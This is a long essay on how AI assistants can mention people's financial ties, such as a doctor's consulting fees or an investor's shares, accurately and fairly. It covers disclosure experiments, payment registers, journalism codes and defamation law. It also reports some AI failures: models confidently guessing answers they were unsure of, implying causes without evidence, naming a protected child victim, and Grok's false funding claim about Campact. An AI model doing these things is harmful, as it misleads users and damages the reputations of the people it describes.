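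The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. It involved 147 students, some of whom had to guess the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and then suggest a figure. The guessers always earned more for being accurate, but the advisers' pay varied:

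- When advisers also earned more for accurate guesses, they suggested $16.48 on average. The jars actually held an average of $18.16.
- When advisers earned more for high guesses and the guessers didn't know it, they suggested $20.16.
- When a note in large bold type told the guessers about this incentive, the advisers suggested $24.16.

The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that guessers earned less with disclosure than without it, while their advisers earned more. The paper offers two explanations: advisers may exaggerate to cancel out the discount they expect, or they may feel free to mislead people who have been warned. In a follow-up, a minority of advisers instead toned their advice down because they thought obvious exaggeration would backfire.

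Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh and had one person in each pair advise the other on which of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A offered better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it, but some advisers would get a roll of their own only if their partner chose die B. Among these advisers' partners, 42% chose die B when the adviser did not disclose this incentive, and 76% did when the adviser disclosed it. With bigger prizes, the figures were 30% and 75%. Partners who got bad advice trusted it less after a disclosure, but they also felt more uncomfortable turning it down in front of the adviser.

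Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when clients can punish them, or when professional norms tell them to put clients first. Sah herself reported the result about norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. For example, some advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and feedback exposed anyone who went outside it. But a doctor who doesn't realise she is biased can usually defend her advice as reasonable. Cain is defending his own experiments, but readers can check this argument against the studies' designs.

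### When somebody else discloses the conflict

An assistant that mentions Dr Lind's fees is a third party, and Sah and colleagues also tested disclosure by a third party. In another experiment, with 72 pairs, every adviser stood to gain if their partner chose the worse die. Half of the advisers disclosed this themselves, and for the other half the researchers told the partner in a private note. After the adviser's own disclosure, 75% of partners chose the worse die, compared with 53% after the note, and trust in the advice was about the same in both groups. The note seems to have warned people while putting less pressure on them. But every partner learned of the conflict, so the experiment can't show that the note was better than no disclosure.

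Dr Lind won't be watching when a user reads a summary of her article, so this pressure hardly arises. She also can't exaggerate in response to the assistant's remark, because she has already written the article. She might have exaggerated if she knew that the magazine would print a note about her fees, and other experts might start exaggerating if they came to expect assistants to mention their ties. The pressure matters more when the user's own doctor recommends a drug and explains that she consults for its maker. Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later, so an assistant can remind the user that they don't have to decide in the consulting room.

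Sah and colleagues suggest that disclosure by a third party may make an adviser look especially untrustworthy, presumably because people wonder why she didn't mention the conflict herself. So if the magazine printed Dr Lind's disclosure under her article, the assistant should cite that disclosure as its source.

A warning from a third party may also fail to correct people's judgment, even if it tells them which way the bias runs. In an experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States, with prizes for accuracy. Each first saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference, perhaps because knowing that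 a figure is too high is of limited help to somebody who has no idea what the right one is.

A second opinion can help readers discount conflicted advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict, but only if they knew which adviser had the conflict, the biased advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. An assistant can often meet the last condition by putting Dr Lind's opinion and the independent evidence in the same paragraph.

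None of these experiments tested a warning from an AI system. People might give an assistant's warning more weight than a printed note because the assistant seems to have nothing to gain, or less weight because they doubt its accuracy.

### Rewriting an answer about Dr Lind

Suppose a user asks for a summary of Dr Lind's article, and the assistant has good evidence that the drug's maker paid her $30,000 in consulting fees last year. It could write this:

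> Dr Lind, who has a conflict of interest because the drug's maker pays her, claims that the new drug is better than the old one because it prevents more heart attacks and her patients tolerate it well. Readers should treat her views with caution.

If it also has the report of the trial she cites, it could write this instead:

> Dr Lind recommends the new drug over the old one. She cites a publicly funded trial in which 3 in 100 patients on the new drug had a heart attack within five years, compared with 4 in 100 on the old one. She says her patients tolerate it better than anything else she has prescribed, but she gives no figures. The drug's maker paid her $30,000 in consulting fees last year. The payment is a reason to check her remark about side effects, though it doesn't show that she is wrong. In the trial, about 6 in 100 patients on each drug stopped taking it because of side effects.

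The first answer casts doubt on everything Dr Lind wrote, including trial figures that don't depend on her word, and advises caution without saying what to be cautious about. The second connects the fees to the one claim that rests on her judgment and gives the reader something to compare that claim with. It also states the amount, so readers don't have to guess whether the fees were trivial or a large part of her income. If the assistant doesn't know the amount, it can just say that she is a paid consultant.

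The direction of the tie is obvious in Dr Lind's case, but sometimes the assistant has to state it. If it says only that Mr Archer has investments in the industry, readers can't tell whether the regulation would help or hurt him. "He owns shares in companies that would have to pay for the changes" is clearer.

The advice not to open with the tie rests more on common sense than on evidence, since none of the experiments described here varied where the tie appeared. The user asked what the article says, and a reader who learns about the money first may read everything after it as advertising. Mentioning the tie later won't prevent overreaction by itself, because in the study by Barnes and colleagues the payment came after the claim and still did a lot of damage. The best place is probably straight after the claim it affects. If the user wants only one sentence, the assistant can write, "Dr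 Lind recommends the new drug, based on a trial and her own patients' experience, and is a paid consultant to its maker."

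## Checking the facts and treating the person fairly

Calling Dr Lind "a paid consultant to its maker" makes three factual claims: that the company pays somebody called Lind, that this is the Lind who wrote the article, and that the arrangement is still in place. If any of them is false, the assistant has harmed her reputation unfairly. If an assistant gets each claim right 97% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get all three right about 91% of the time, so about one disclosure in eleven would be wrong.

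An assistant can catch many of these mistakes by checking in a fixed order before it volunteers a tie:

1. Confirm who the person is. Her name has to match, and so do at least two other details, such as her hospital and her specialty.
2. Find a primary record of the tie, such as an entry in a payments register, rather than a website that repeats the claim.
3. Confirm when the tie began and ended, and how large it was.
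4. Look for the person's own disclosure, or for her reply if somebody has already criticised her over it.
5. If any of these checks fails, leave the tie out.

The assistant should first confirm whose payment record it has found. Suppose a register lists two cardiologists called Anna Lind, and only the one in Oregon has consulting fees. If the magazine lists its author as working in Ohio, the assistant shouldn't connect her to the fees. She might have moved, but the assistant would need a record of the move before doing so.

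If the assistant finds no reply from Dr Lind, the check hasn't failed, since most people never comment publicly on their fees. But if she disputes the record and the assistant can't tell who is right, it should leave the payment out of a summary, though it can still summarise everything else. When a user asks directly whether the company pays her, the assistant should say what it found and what it couldn't confirm.

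### What the registers show and leave out

Which register to search depends on who the person is and who might be paying.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Open Payments (US) | Payments from drug and device makers to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals | Clinicians abroad, most researchers who aren't clinicians, recent payments |
| Journal disclosure forms | Ties that authors report, usually over the previous three years | Anything the author omits, most amounts, changes since publication |
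| Register of Members' Financial Interests (UK) | MPs' outside earnings, gifts and larger shareholdings | Most shareholdings worth £70,000 or less, and everybody who isn't an MP |
| Company filings | Directors and large owners, such as holders of more than 5% of a US listed company | Smaller stakes and recent trades |
| Lobbying registers | Who pays registered lobbyists and, in the US, on which issues | Articles and interviews and, in the UK, lobbyists whom companies employ directly |

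The delays matter most for how the assistant words a disclosure. The US government publishes each year's Open Payments data by the end of the following June, so in December 2026 the newest full year is 2025. An assistant can write that the drug's maker paid Dr Lind $30,000 in 2025, but the register can't show that it pays her now. To say that, the assistant needs a newer source, such as the magazine's own note. Journal forms, by contrast, may be recent but list ties that have ended. They ask about the past three years, so a form from 2026 may include consulting work that ended in 2023.

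An assistant can also easily misstate how much money a person received. Open Payments lists consulting fees, meals and research funding separately, and research money often goes to the hospital running a trial, with a doctor listed as lead investigator. If an assistant added research money to Dr Lind's fees, it could make her appear to have received far more than she did.

For Mr Archer, the investor, the assistant would probably start with his fund's filings. Large US investment managers have to list most of their US-listed shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so on 13 August the latest filing may still show what the fund held on 31 March, 135 days earlier. The list also omits bets that a share price will fall. A fund that appears to own part of an industry may have bet more heavily against it, in which case a costly regulation would make the fund money. The assistant should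 therefore say what the filing lists and not claim to know Mr Archer's overall position.

Given these gaps, the assistant shouldn't tell a user that Dr Lind has no conflicts of interest just because its search found none.

### How often assistants get people wrong

OpenAI used to measure hallucinations about people directly, using PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts in their lives. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 33% for o3, 48% for the smaller o4-mini and 16% for the older o1. o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, because it made more claims overall. OpenAI has since retired o3 and o4-mini, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

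AI assistants are much more accurate about people when they can look things up. Researchers often test biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and checks each one against a source. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that FActScore found support for only 58% of the claims in an early ChatGPT's biographies, and 66% when the system could retrieve documents. By 2025 the gap was wider. Without browsing, seven models had error rates between 3.7% and 37.7% on this test, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, five of those models had error rates between 1.0% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

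The companies' 2026 reports show further progress, but they don't give separate factual error results for questions about people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors again, on conversations in which users had caught earlier models making mistakes.

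Newer models aren't always more cautious, though. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 when it had to answer factual questions from memory, so it gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Guessing may raise a model's score on a quiz, but a wrong guess about who pays Dr Lind harms her more than a missing answer harms the user.

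The most recent figures on real people come from Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They collected 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out, then asked models without web search which scientist each one described. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with a range where the result depended on how much the model reasoned first.

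| Model | From memory | With both scientists' profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5–3.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3–11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2–23.9% | 0–0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6–37.2% | 0–3.4% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have raised its score, and the newest models probably do better than any of these, so the contrast between the two columns is more useful than the ranking. Models made many of their mistakes despite knowing the relevant facts. In its quicker setting, Claude answered separate questions about both scientists correctly 76% of the time, but still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. An assistant that knows a lot about Dr Lind can therefore still confuse her with a similar cardiologist, and it should compare their records instead of relying on its memory.

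The scientists in Hu and colleagues' study had similar careers but different names. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) comes closer to the problem of namesakes. It describes how two Claude models judged whether 372 borderline pairs of similar author names in transportation research belonged to the same person, using details such as journals, paper titles and coauthors. The models agreed on only 42% of the pairs. Both were highly confident that seven pairs were the same person, but one of those pairs, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, are different researchers who share coauthors. Colleagues with similar names may well share a hospital and a specialty too, so for a common name the assistant should look for something unique, such as a medical licence number.

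Even after finding the right records, an assistant can attach a fact to the wrong person. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied this kind of error in AI agents that compared products or handled customer service. In between 0.4% and 54.1% of runs, depending on the model and task, the agent chose one item and then described it with details that its evidence about that item didn't support. These rates don't carry over to questions about people, because the models were open-weight and weaker than the leading assistants, and the researchers had selected the shopping runs to contain many such errors.

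An assistant describing a person would probably make the same kinds of mistake as one recommending products. In the shopping runs, most errors came from treating something the customer had asked for as a fact about the product. Similarly, if a user asks "Is Dr Lind another of these paid experts?", the assistant might report the user's suspicion as a finding. Zhu and colleagues reduced the share of shopping runs with an error from 51.4% to 6.2% by comparing risky claims with the evidence for the chosen item alone, then correcting or deleting claims the evidence didn't support. The edited answers kept about four-fifths of the original claims. Zhu and colleagues scored the results largely with their own detection method, which may make the improvement look bigger than it was. An assistant could still apply the same check to each fact about a person.

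A simpler safeguard is to check for namesakes before researching the person. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that collects an expert's public work, but first runs one web search and asks a model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, and if no user is available, the tool stops. An assistant that writes summaries could ask "Do you mean the cardiologist in Ohio?" only when the user's question is about her. If the user just wants a summary, it's better to leave out the tie than to interrupt with a question.

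### What broadcasters found in assistants' news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest studies of assistants' mistakes about current events. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. Search Engine Journal reports that the answers came from the free versions in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. ASIS International reports that 31% had sourcing problems, and that the share of answers to BBC questions with significant issues had fallen from 51% in an earlier study to 37%.

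The broadcasters have an interest here too. EBU and BBC complain in their report that AI assistants are reducing traffic to publishers, and EBU (2025) has been pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media pluralism. Journalists judging a competitor decided what counted as significant, so readers have some reason to be cautious about the 45%. The report's examples of individual mistakes are easier to trust, because anyone can compare an answer with the article it cites. The assistants have also changed a lot since 2025, so the study is now more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes they make than how often they make them.

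In *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) turned the findings into a checklist for developers and newsrooms. It covers accuracy, context, the difference between opinion and fact, and sourcing, and uses real answers to illustrate failures in each. One of its sourcing criteria is "appropriate disclosure about the affiliations or partisanship of sources". In one example, a user asked Perplexity why Ukraine's president doesn't wear suits, and the answer quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance. The BBC's evaluator considered this misleading. A cousin could be an ally or a critic of the vice-president, so an assistant that mentioned the relationship would also need to find out which.

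Other examples match the mistakes that an assistant could make about Dr Lind:

- Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't joined, citing an article that had been accurate in 2023. An old profile could mislead an assistant in the same way about a consulting job that has ended.
- Gemini and ChatGPT gave links to articles that the Norwegian and Portuguese broadcasters had never published. An assistant should open the record of a payment before citing it.
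- Copilot connected the reaction to an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk with his later resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump, implying that one caused the other. It offered no evidence for this.
- Perplexity found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk hadn't made one. The same reasoning would turn an empty payments search into a clean bill of health.

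The Musk example comes closest to attributing a motive. An answer that mentions Dr Lind's fees and then her praise can get every fact right and still imply that the fees caused the praise, which nobody has shown.

### What journalists owe the people they name

Journalists' codes have separate rules for affiliations and accusations, and they favour openness about affiliations. The Society of Professional Journalists, in its code of ethics, tells American reporters to identify sources clearly so that the public can judge their reliability and motives. The BBC, in its editorial guidelines, warns staff not to assume that academics, charities and think tanks are unbiased, and asks for appropriate information about contributors' affiliations, funding and viewpoints when it is relevant. An assistant does much the same when it mentions Dr Lind's fees alongside her opinion of the drug.

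Under the codes, reporters should also contact anyone their story may damage. The Associated Press requires its journalists to make significant efforts to reach anyone a story may portray negatively, and to give them reasonable time to respond. Under the fairness section of the Broadcasting Code from Ofcom, the UK regulator, a programme that alleges wrongdoing or incompetence should normally give those concerned an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond. Broadcasters must also avoid omitting material facts in a way that is unfair to somebody.

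Under these codes, a reporter would normally have to ask Dr Lind to respond before publishing an allegation such as "She praised the drug because the company pays her." Reporting that a payment appears on an official register isn't an allegation of wrongdoing. Dr Lind has also had a chance to object to the entry, because doctors can review and dispute their Open Payments entries before the government publishes them.

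Editors often avoid claims about intent even when they are sure that a statement is false. In January 2017, listeners asked why the US broadcaster NPR hadn't called President Trump's false statements lies. NPR reporter Mary Louise Kelly explained that a lie involves an intention to deceive, and that she couldn't see inside Trump's head. She could report what he had said and how it compared with the facts. Michael Oreskes, then NPR's head of news, added that words like "lie" push people away.

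Other editors disagreed, and The New York Times used "lie" in a headline the same week about Trump's claim that illegal votes had cost him the popular vote. One argument for the word is that somebody who repeats a claim after many public corrections probably knows that it's false. A payment record provides no comparable evidence of Dr Lind's state of mind, so even editors who accept this argument would have no grounds for saying why she praised the drug.

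News organisations don't always meet their own standards on affiliations. In *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (2023), Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, examined coverage of US military support for Ukraine in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. He reported that about 85% of the think-tank mentions he counted were of organisations with defence-industry funding, and that the papers rarely told readers about it. The Quincy Institute campaigns for a more restrained US foreign policy, so it has an interest in this finding. Some of the mentions may also have needed no disclosure, for example if an analyst was only describing where the front line was. Still, an assistant that relies on newspapers to disclose relevant ties will often miss them.

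### Wikipedia's stricter rules

Like an AI assistant, Wikipedia's volunteers write about living people from documents, usually without contacting them, and a mistake can reach a very large audience. Under Wikipedia's policy on living people, editors should immediately remove contentious claims that are unsourced or poorly sourced. An allegation about a public figure should have several reliable sources, and if the person has denied it, the article should say so.

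Another policy forbids editors to combine sources to state or imply a conclusion that none of them reaches. One of its examples is a sentence saying the United Nations aims to maintain international peace, but there have been 160 wars since its creation. Both halves may be true, but the word "but" suggests that the organisation has failed, so an editor would need a source that argues this.

Taken strictly, the rule would also stop an assistant from writing "Dr Lind recommends the drug. Its maker paid her $30,000 in 2025" unless someone had already published the connection. That seems too strict for a private answer to one user, because it doesn't take an expert to see that the company gains if readers believe her. The rule is right about anything beyond stating the two facts, so the assistant shouldn't join the sentences with words such as "but" or "despite", which hint at a conclusion without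 stating it.

Wikipedia also discourages editors from building claims about living people out of court files and other public documents, which conflicts with the advice to find a primary record. The policy's reasoning is sound, since an amateur searching official files can easily pick the wrong person or misunderstand a document. But an assistant that followed the policy completely would depend on journalists who often don't mention ties.

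A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to consider why a record exists. Governments created Open Payments and the register of MPs' interests so that the public could see these ties, and the entries mean roughly what they appear to mean. Court files and property records serve other purposes and contain a great deal of private information. An assistant shouldn't search them for a tie that the user hasn't asked about. If a reliable newspaper has reported a relevant lawsuit, the assistant can cite the newspaper.

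### What can replace a telephone call to Mr Archer

An assistant can't call Mr Archer before it answers, and a call about every reader of his interviews would be a burden to him. Suppose it has found a filing showing that his fund owns shares in three companies the regulation would hurt financially. The assistant could look for a response he has already published, say what date the information is from, or offer him a way to correct it.

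The assistant can't call Mr Archer, but it can look for a response he has already published. If he told a newspaper last month that the fund had sold one of the three holdings, the assistant should check this if it can and otherwise report what he said. But the response has to address the same point. A statement that he always acts in the public interest doesn't show whether he still owns the shares, and quoting it would only make the answer look fair. If the assistant finds no response, it shouldn't write that he "has not commented", because readers would assume that somebody had asked him. A broadcaster can report that someone declined to take part, but only if it had invited them.

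Dating the information takes only a few words. "His fund's latest filing lists shares in three of the affected companies on 30 September 2026" stays true even if the fund sold everything in October. Many readers will still assume that Mr Archer's fund owns the shares today, so when a holding matters a lot to the answer, the assistant can add that it may have changed.

Corrections are the weakest of the three. When a newspaper amends an article, later readers see the change. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so a correction in one conversation may not stop it from repeating the mistake to the next user, and earlier users won't hear about it. Mr Archer may never find out what the assistant said. Developers could offer a correction form to people who don't use the product, and have the assistant check a list of confirmed corrections before it mentions a tie. Linking to the filing also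 helps. If Mr Archer gets an error in the filing fixed, later answers that consult it should be right too.

Together, these measures seem good enough for reporting a tie that appears on an official record, because the codes require a chance to respond mainly when somebody alleges misconduct. They aren't good enough for the claim that Mr Archer opposes the regulation to protect his shares. A reporter should put that claim to him before publishing it, but the assistant can't contact him. If a newspaper has already made the accusation and printed his answer, the assistant can describe both to a user who asks about it.

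### Why Ms Rowe needs more protection

All of these measures depend on Mr Archer being a public figure. His fund files reports, newspapers print his replies, and he probably employs people who notice mistakes about him. Ms Rowe, who objects to the building next to her house, has none of this. An assistant is also more likely to make mistakes about her. Hu and colleagues found that every model made fewer mistakes when at least one of the two scientists was very famous, and Ms Rowe is far more obscure than any scientist in their study.

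Ms Rowe also has a stronger claim to be left alone. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code, private people have a greater right to control information about themselves than public figures and people who seek power or attention. She did speak to a newspaper, so it's fair to discuss her objection and repeat that she lives next door, but she didn't invite anyone to look up her mortgage or employer.

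An assistant can ignore this distinction even when no one intends harm. Yezza and colleagues describe how ChatGPT, when asked about a Norwegian criminal case, named a young victim whom the country's news outlets had generally chosen not to name. The name may have been accurate and available online, but those outlets had judged that publishing it would be unfair to a child.

An assistant should volunteer a private person's tie only if something the user provided or a reliable publication already connects it with what the person said. It shouldn't go looking for one. If the local paper reports that a rival developer pays Ms Rowe to organise objections, the payment is material and the assistant can mention it, along with any answer she gave the paper.

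Suppose instead that the assistant finds a company filing that lists an "E. Rowe" as a director of the rival developer. If the name were Mr Archer's, the assistant could compare the filing with his published biography and his other directorships. For Ms Rowe there is probably nothing to compare it with, and if the assistant mentions the filing and the director is somebody else, she may have to explain to her neighbours that she doesn't work for a property company. The assistant should summarise her objection and leave the filing out.

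## Wording the disclosure within the law

Suppose the assistant ignores the risk of a mix-up and tells a user that the neighbour, Ms Rowe, is a director of the rival developer. If the director is a different E. Rowe, the neighbour may be able to sue for defamation, the legal wrong of damaging somebody's reputation with a false statement. What she would have to prove depends on where she sues.

### What Ms Rowe would have to prove

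In both the United States and England, she would first need to show three things:

1. **The statement is damaging.** It would make ordinary people think worse of her. Calling her a neighbour of the site wouldn't do that, but saying that she works for a rival while posing as a worried resident might.
2. **It is about her.** Readers can tell whom it means, even if it doesn't give her name.
3. **Somebody else received it.** Lawyers call this publication, but one reader is enough, so a private answer to a single user counts.

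English courts presume that a damaging statement is false, so the developer would have to prove that it was substantially true. In the US, the person suing usually has to prove that it was false, at least when it concerns a matter of public interest. The Defamation Act 2013 partly offsets this difference by requiring a claimant in England to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. One wrong answer to a stranger in another country may not meet that test, but the same answer given to 200 people in her town could.

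English and US law also differ on fault. In England, Ms Rowe wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, although a publisher has a defence if it reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest. In the US, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence, and a public figure has to prove "actual malice". Under the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), this means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. It doesn't mean spite. The evidence of actual malice must also be "clear and convincing", which is a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not.

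Mr Archer would probably count as a public figure, at least in the debate over the regulation, but Ms Rowe probably wouldn't. So if an assistant made the same careless mistake about both of them, she might win a case in a US court that he would lose.

Attributing the claim to somebody else usually doesn't help. Both systems generally treat a person who repeats a defamatory claim as if they had made it, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. If an assistant writes "critics say Ms Rowe works for a rival", showing that critics said so is not by itself a defence.

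### Whether a motive is a fact or an opinion

Courts protect opinions more than factual claims, and a statement about somebody's motive can be either. The leading US case is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). After a brawl at a school wrestling match in Ohio, a newspaper columnist wrote that everyone who had been there knew the coach had lied under oath about it. The Supreme Court held that opinions have no blanket exemption from defamation law. "In my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much harm as "Jones is a liar", because it suggests that the speaker knows facts that prove it. The test is whether a statement implies something that evidence could show to be false. The accusation of perjury did, since a court could compare the coach's testimony with what happened.

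A guess about motive is often harder to disprove than a factual claim. In *Haynes v. Knopf* (1993), a man sued over his portrayal in a history of Black migration to Chicago, which included a former partner's view of why he had behaved as he did. Judge Richard Posner wrote that people are "entitled to speculate on a person's motives" from the known facts of that person's behaviour. This protection applies only when the statement is plainly speculation, and is lost if the speaker seems to be claiming inside knowledge.

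The English courts reached a similar result in *Branson v Bower* (2001). The journalist Tom Bower had suggested that Richard Branson's bid to run the National Lottery had less to do with charity than with self-promotion. The Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that readers would take this as comment, a conclusion Bower had drawn from the facts.

The Defamation Act 2013 replaced the old defence of fair comment with one called honest opinion. It has three conditions:

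- The statement was one of opinion.
- It indicated the basis of the opinion, at least in general terms.
- An honest person could have held the opinion on the basis of a fact that existed when the statement appeared. (Facts asserted in certain legally protected reports also count.)

The second condition explains why an opinion is safer when the assistant states its basis. If an assistant writes only "Mr Archer opposes the regulation for selfish reasons", a reader may assume that it has seen private emails. If it writes "His fund owns shares in three of the affected companies, so I suspect his reasons are selfish", the reader can see the evidence and may well think it weak. The basis also has to be true. If the fund sold the shares last year, the second version is worse than a plain factual mistake, because it also insults him.

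In May 2026, a regional court in Munich applied the same reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). One Overview stated that a publishing house was known for dubious business practices. The court classed this as an opinion, because "dubious" is a judgment, but banned it anyway. The judgment rested mainly on an alleged link between the publisher and some other companies. The publisher gave sworn evidence that no such link existed, and Google produced nothing to contradict that.

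The Munich judges held that this opinion deserved less protection because an algorithm had generated it, so it didn't express anybody's conviction and was mainly part of Google's business. English law could cause a similar difficulty. The defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion, and probably nobody at the company that built the assistant has ever thought about Mr Archer's motives. A newspaper columnist who guesses at them may therefore have a defence that an AI developer lacks.

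A harsh opinion can be lawful if it has a solid public basis. According to Particle.news' *Hamburg Court Lets Campact Call Theo Müller an AfD Supporter*, the court allowed the campaign group Campact to call Müller, a German dairy entrepreneur, an AfD supporter in a satirical slogan about the far-right party. He had told a newspaper in 2024 that he was somewhere between an observer and a sympathiser, and the judges found that he had not thoroughly distanced himself from the party. They didn't require proof of donations. "Supports" can be an opinion in that context, unlike "donated €50,000 to", which is always a factual claim.

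### How true facts can add up to a false claim

An assistant can also defame somebody using only true statements, if together they imply something false and damaging. Lawyers call this a defamatory implication. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), a newspaper accurately reported that a woman had gone to Mrs Nichols's home, found her own husband there with Mrs Nichols, and shot her. It left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were also in the room, so readers could easily conclude that Mrs Nichols was having an affair. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the truth of each statement was no defence if the overall meaning was false.

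Suppose an assistant writes, "The company first paid Dr Lind in February. In March she published an article praising its drug." Both sentences may be accurate, but if she had been recommending the drug since 2019, together they suggest a change of mind that never happened. The assistant can fix this by adding the missing fact or dropping the dates. It may not know about her earlier articles, so it has good reason not to arrange payments and opinions into a timeline unless it has checked what came before.

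Courts don't hold writers responsible for every conclusion a reader might draw. The Munich publisher also asked for a ban on the claim that it sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. LG München I refused, because neither Overview contained that claim and readers could at most have inferred it. Under German law, an implied meaning can be unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers would unavoidably infer. Otherwise writers would have to think of every possible inference and reject each one in advance. English courts instead ask what an ordinary reasonable reader would take the whole text to mean.

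Under either test, the wording "Dr Lind recommends the drug. Its maker paid her $30,000 in 2025" looks fairly safe if both facts are right, because readers can still think the company hired her for views she already held. Starting the second sentence with "Unsurprisingly" would make it riskier.

### Five ways to describe Mr Archer's shares

The table rates five wordings by how difficult they would be to defend. In an English court, the developer would have to prove the facts in the third column, while in a US court Mr Archer would normally have to disprove them. The ratings are rough because the difficulty also depends heavily on the country, the context and the rest of the answer.

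| Wording | What it asserts | What would have to be true | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mr Archer owns shares in companies the rule would affect." | A shareholding and the reach of the rule | He owns the shares now and the rule covers those companies | Low |
| "Mr Archer stands to lose money if the rule passes." | The effect on his overall finances | His losses would outweigh any gains, including from bets against the industry | Low |
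| "Mr Archer didn't tell viewers that he owns the shares." | An omission, and perhaps concealment | He owned them at the time, and viewers didn't hear about them from him | Medium |
| "Mr Archer probably opposes the rule because of his shares." | A motive, offered as a guess | The facts behind the guess | Medium if the answer gives those facts, otherwise higher |
| "Mr Archer is lying to protect his money." | A falsehood, knowledge of it and a motive | He said something false, knew it was false and did it for the money | High |

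Most people wouldn't think worse of an investor for owning shares, so the first wording probably isn't damaging even if it is out of date. The second is also fairly harmless, but his fund's filings can't prove it because they don't show his overall position. "His fund's latest filing lists shares in three companies that would have to pay for the changes" tells the user nearly as much and can be proved with just the filing and the text of the regulation.

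The third wording suggests that he hid something, even though it sounds neutral. He may have told the interviewer about the shares, and the programme may have cut that part. An assistant that has only a transcript of the broadcast should write that the transcript doesn't mention the shares, if it needs to raise the point at all.

The fourth may qualify as opinion in both countries, but it still attributes a motive, and it adds nothing to what the user already knows from the shareholding.

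The fifth is the most dangerous because each part needs its own evidence. Suppose Mr Archer said that his companies would move abroad if the regulation passed, but they stayed. His forecast was wrong, but he may have believed it. If he had told colleagues in a memo the week before the interview that the companies would never move, that would be evidence that he lied. It still wouldn't show that he lied to protect his money rather than his political allies or his pride.

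### What courts have decided about AI systems

The closest case involved a false statement about an organization's funding. On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a user of the social network X a list of German institutions that it described as heavily dependent on state money. Grok included Campact and said that a high share of its income came from federal funds. Campact relies on private donations, according to heise's *LG Hamburg*. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court ordered xAI on 23 September 2025 not to repeat the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

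Several points in the order apply to volunteered ties. The court treated the funding claim as a statement of fact. Because the claim was damaging in context, xAI had to show it was true, but offered no evidence. It made no difference that an AI had written the post, and the court thought that, if anything, users would trust it more because Grok describes its own statements as based on facts. xAI had also adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account.

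This was an interim order, and heise reported that the main proceedings were still pending. *Campact v. XAI*, an entry in the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker, lists only the September 2025 order. *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, is dated March 2026 but may describe the same order.

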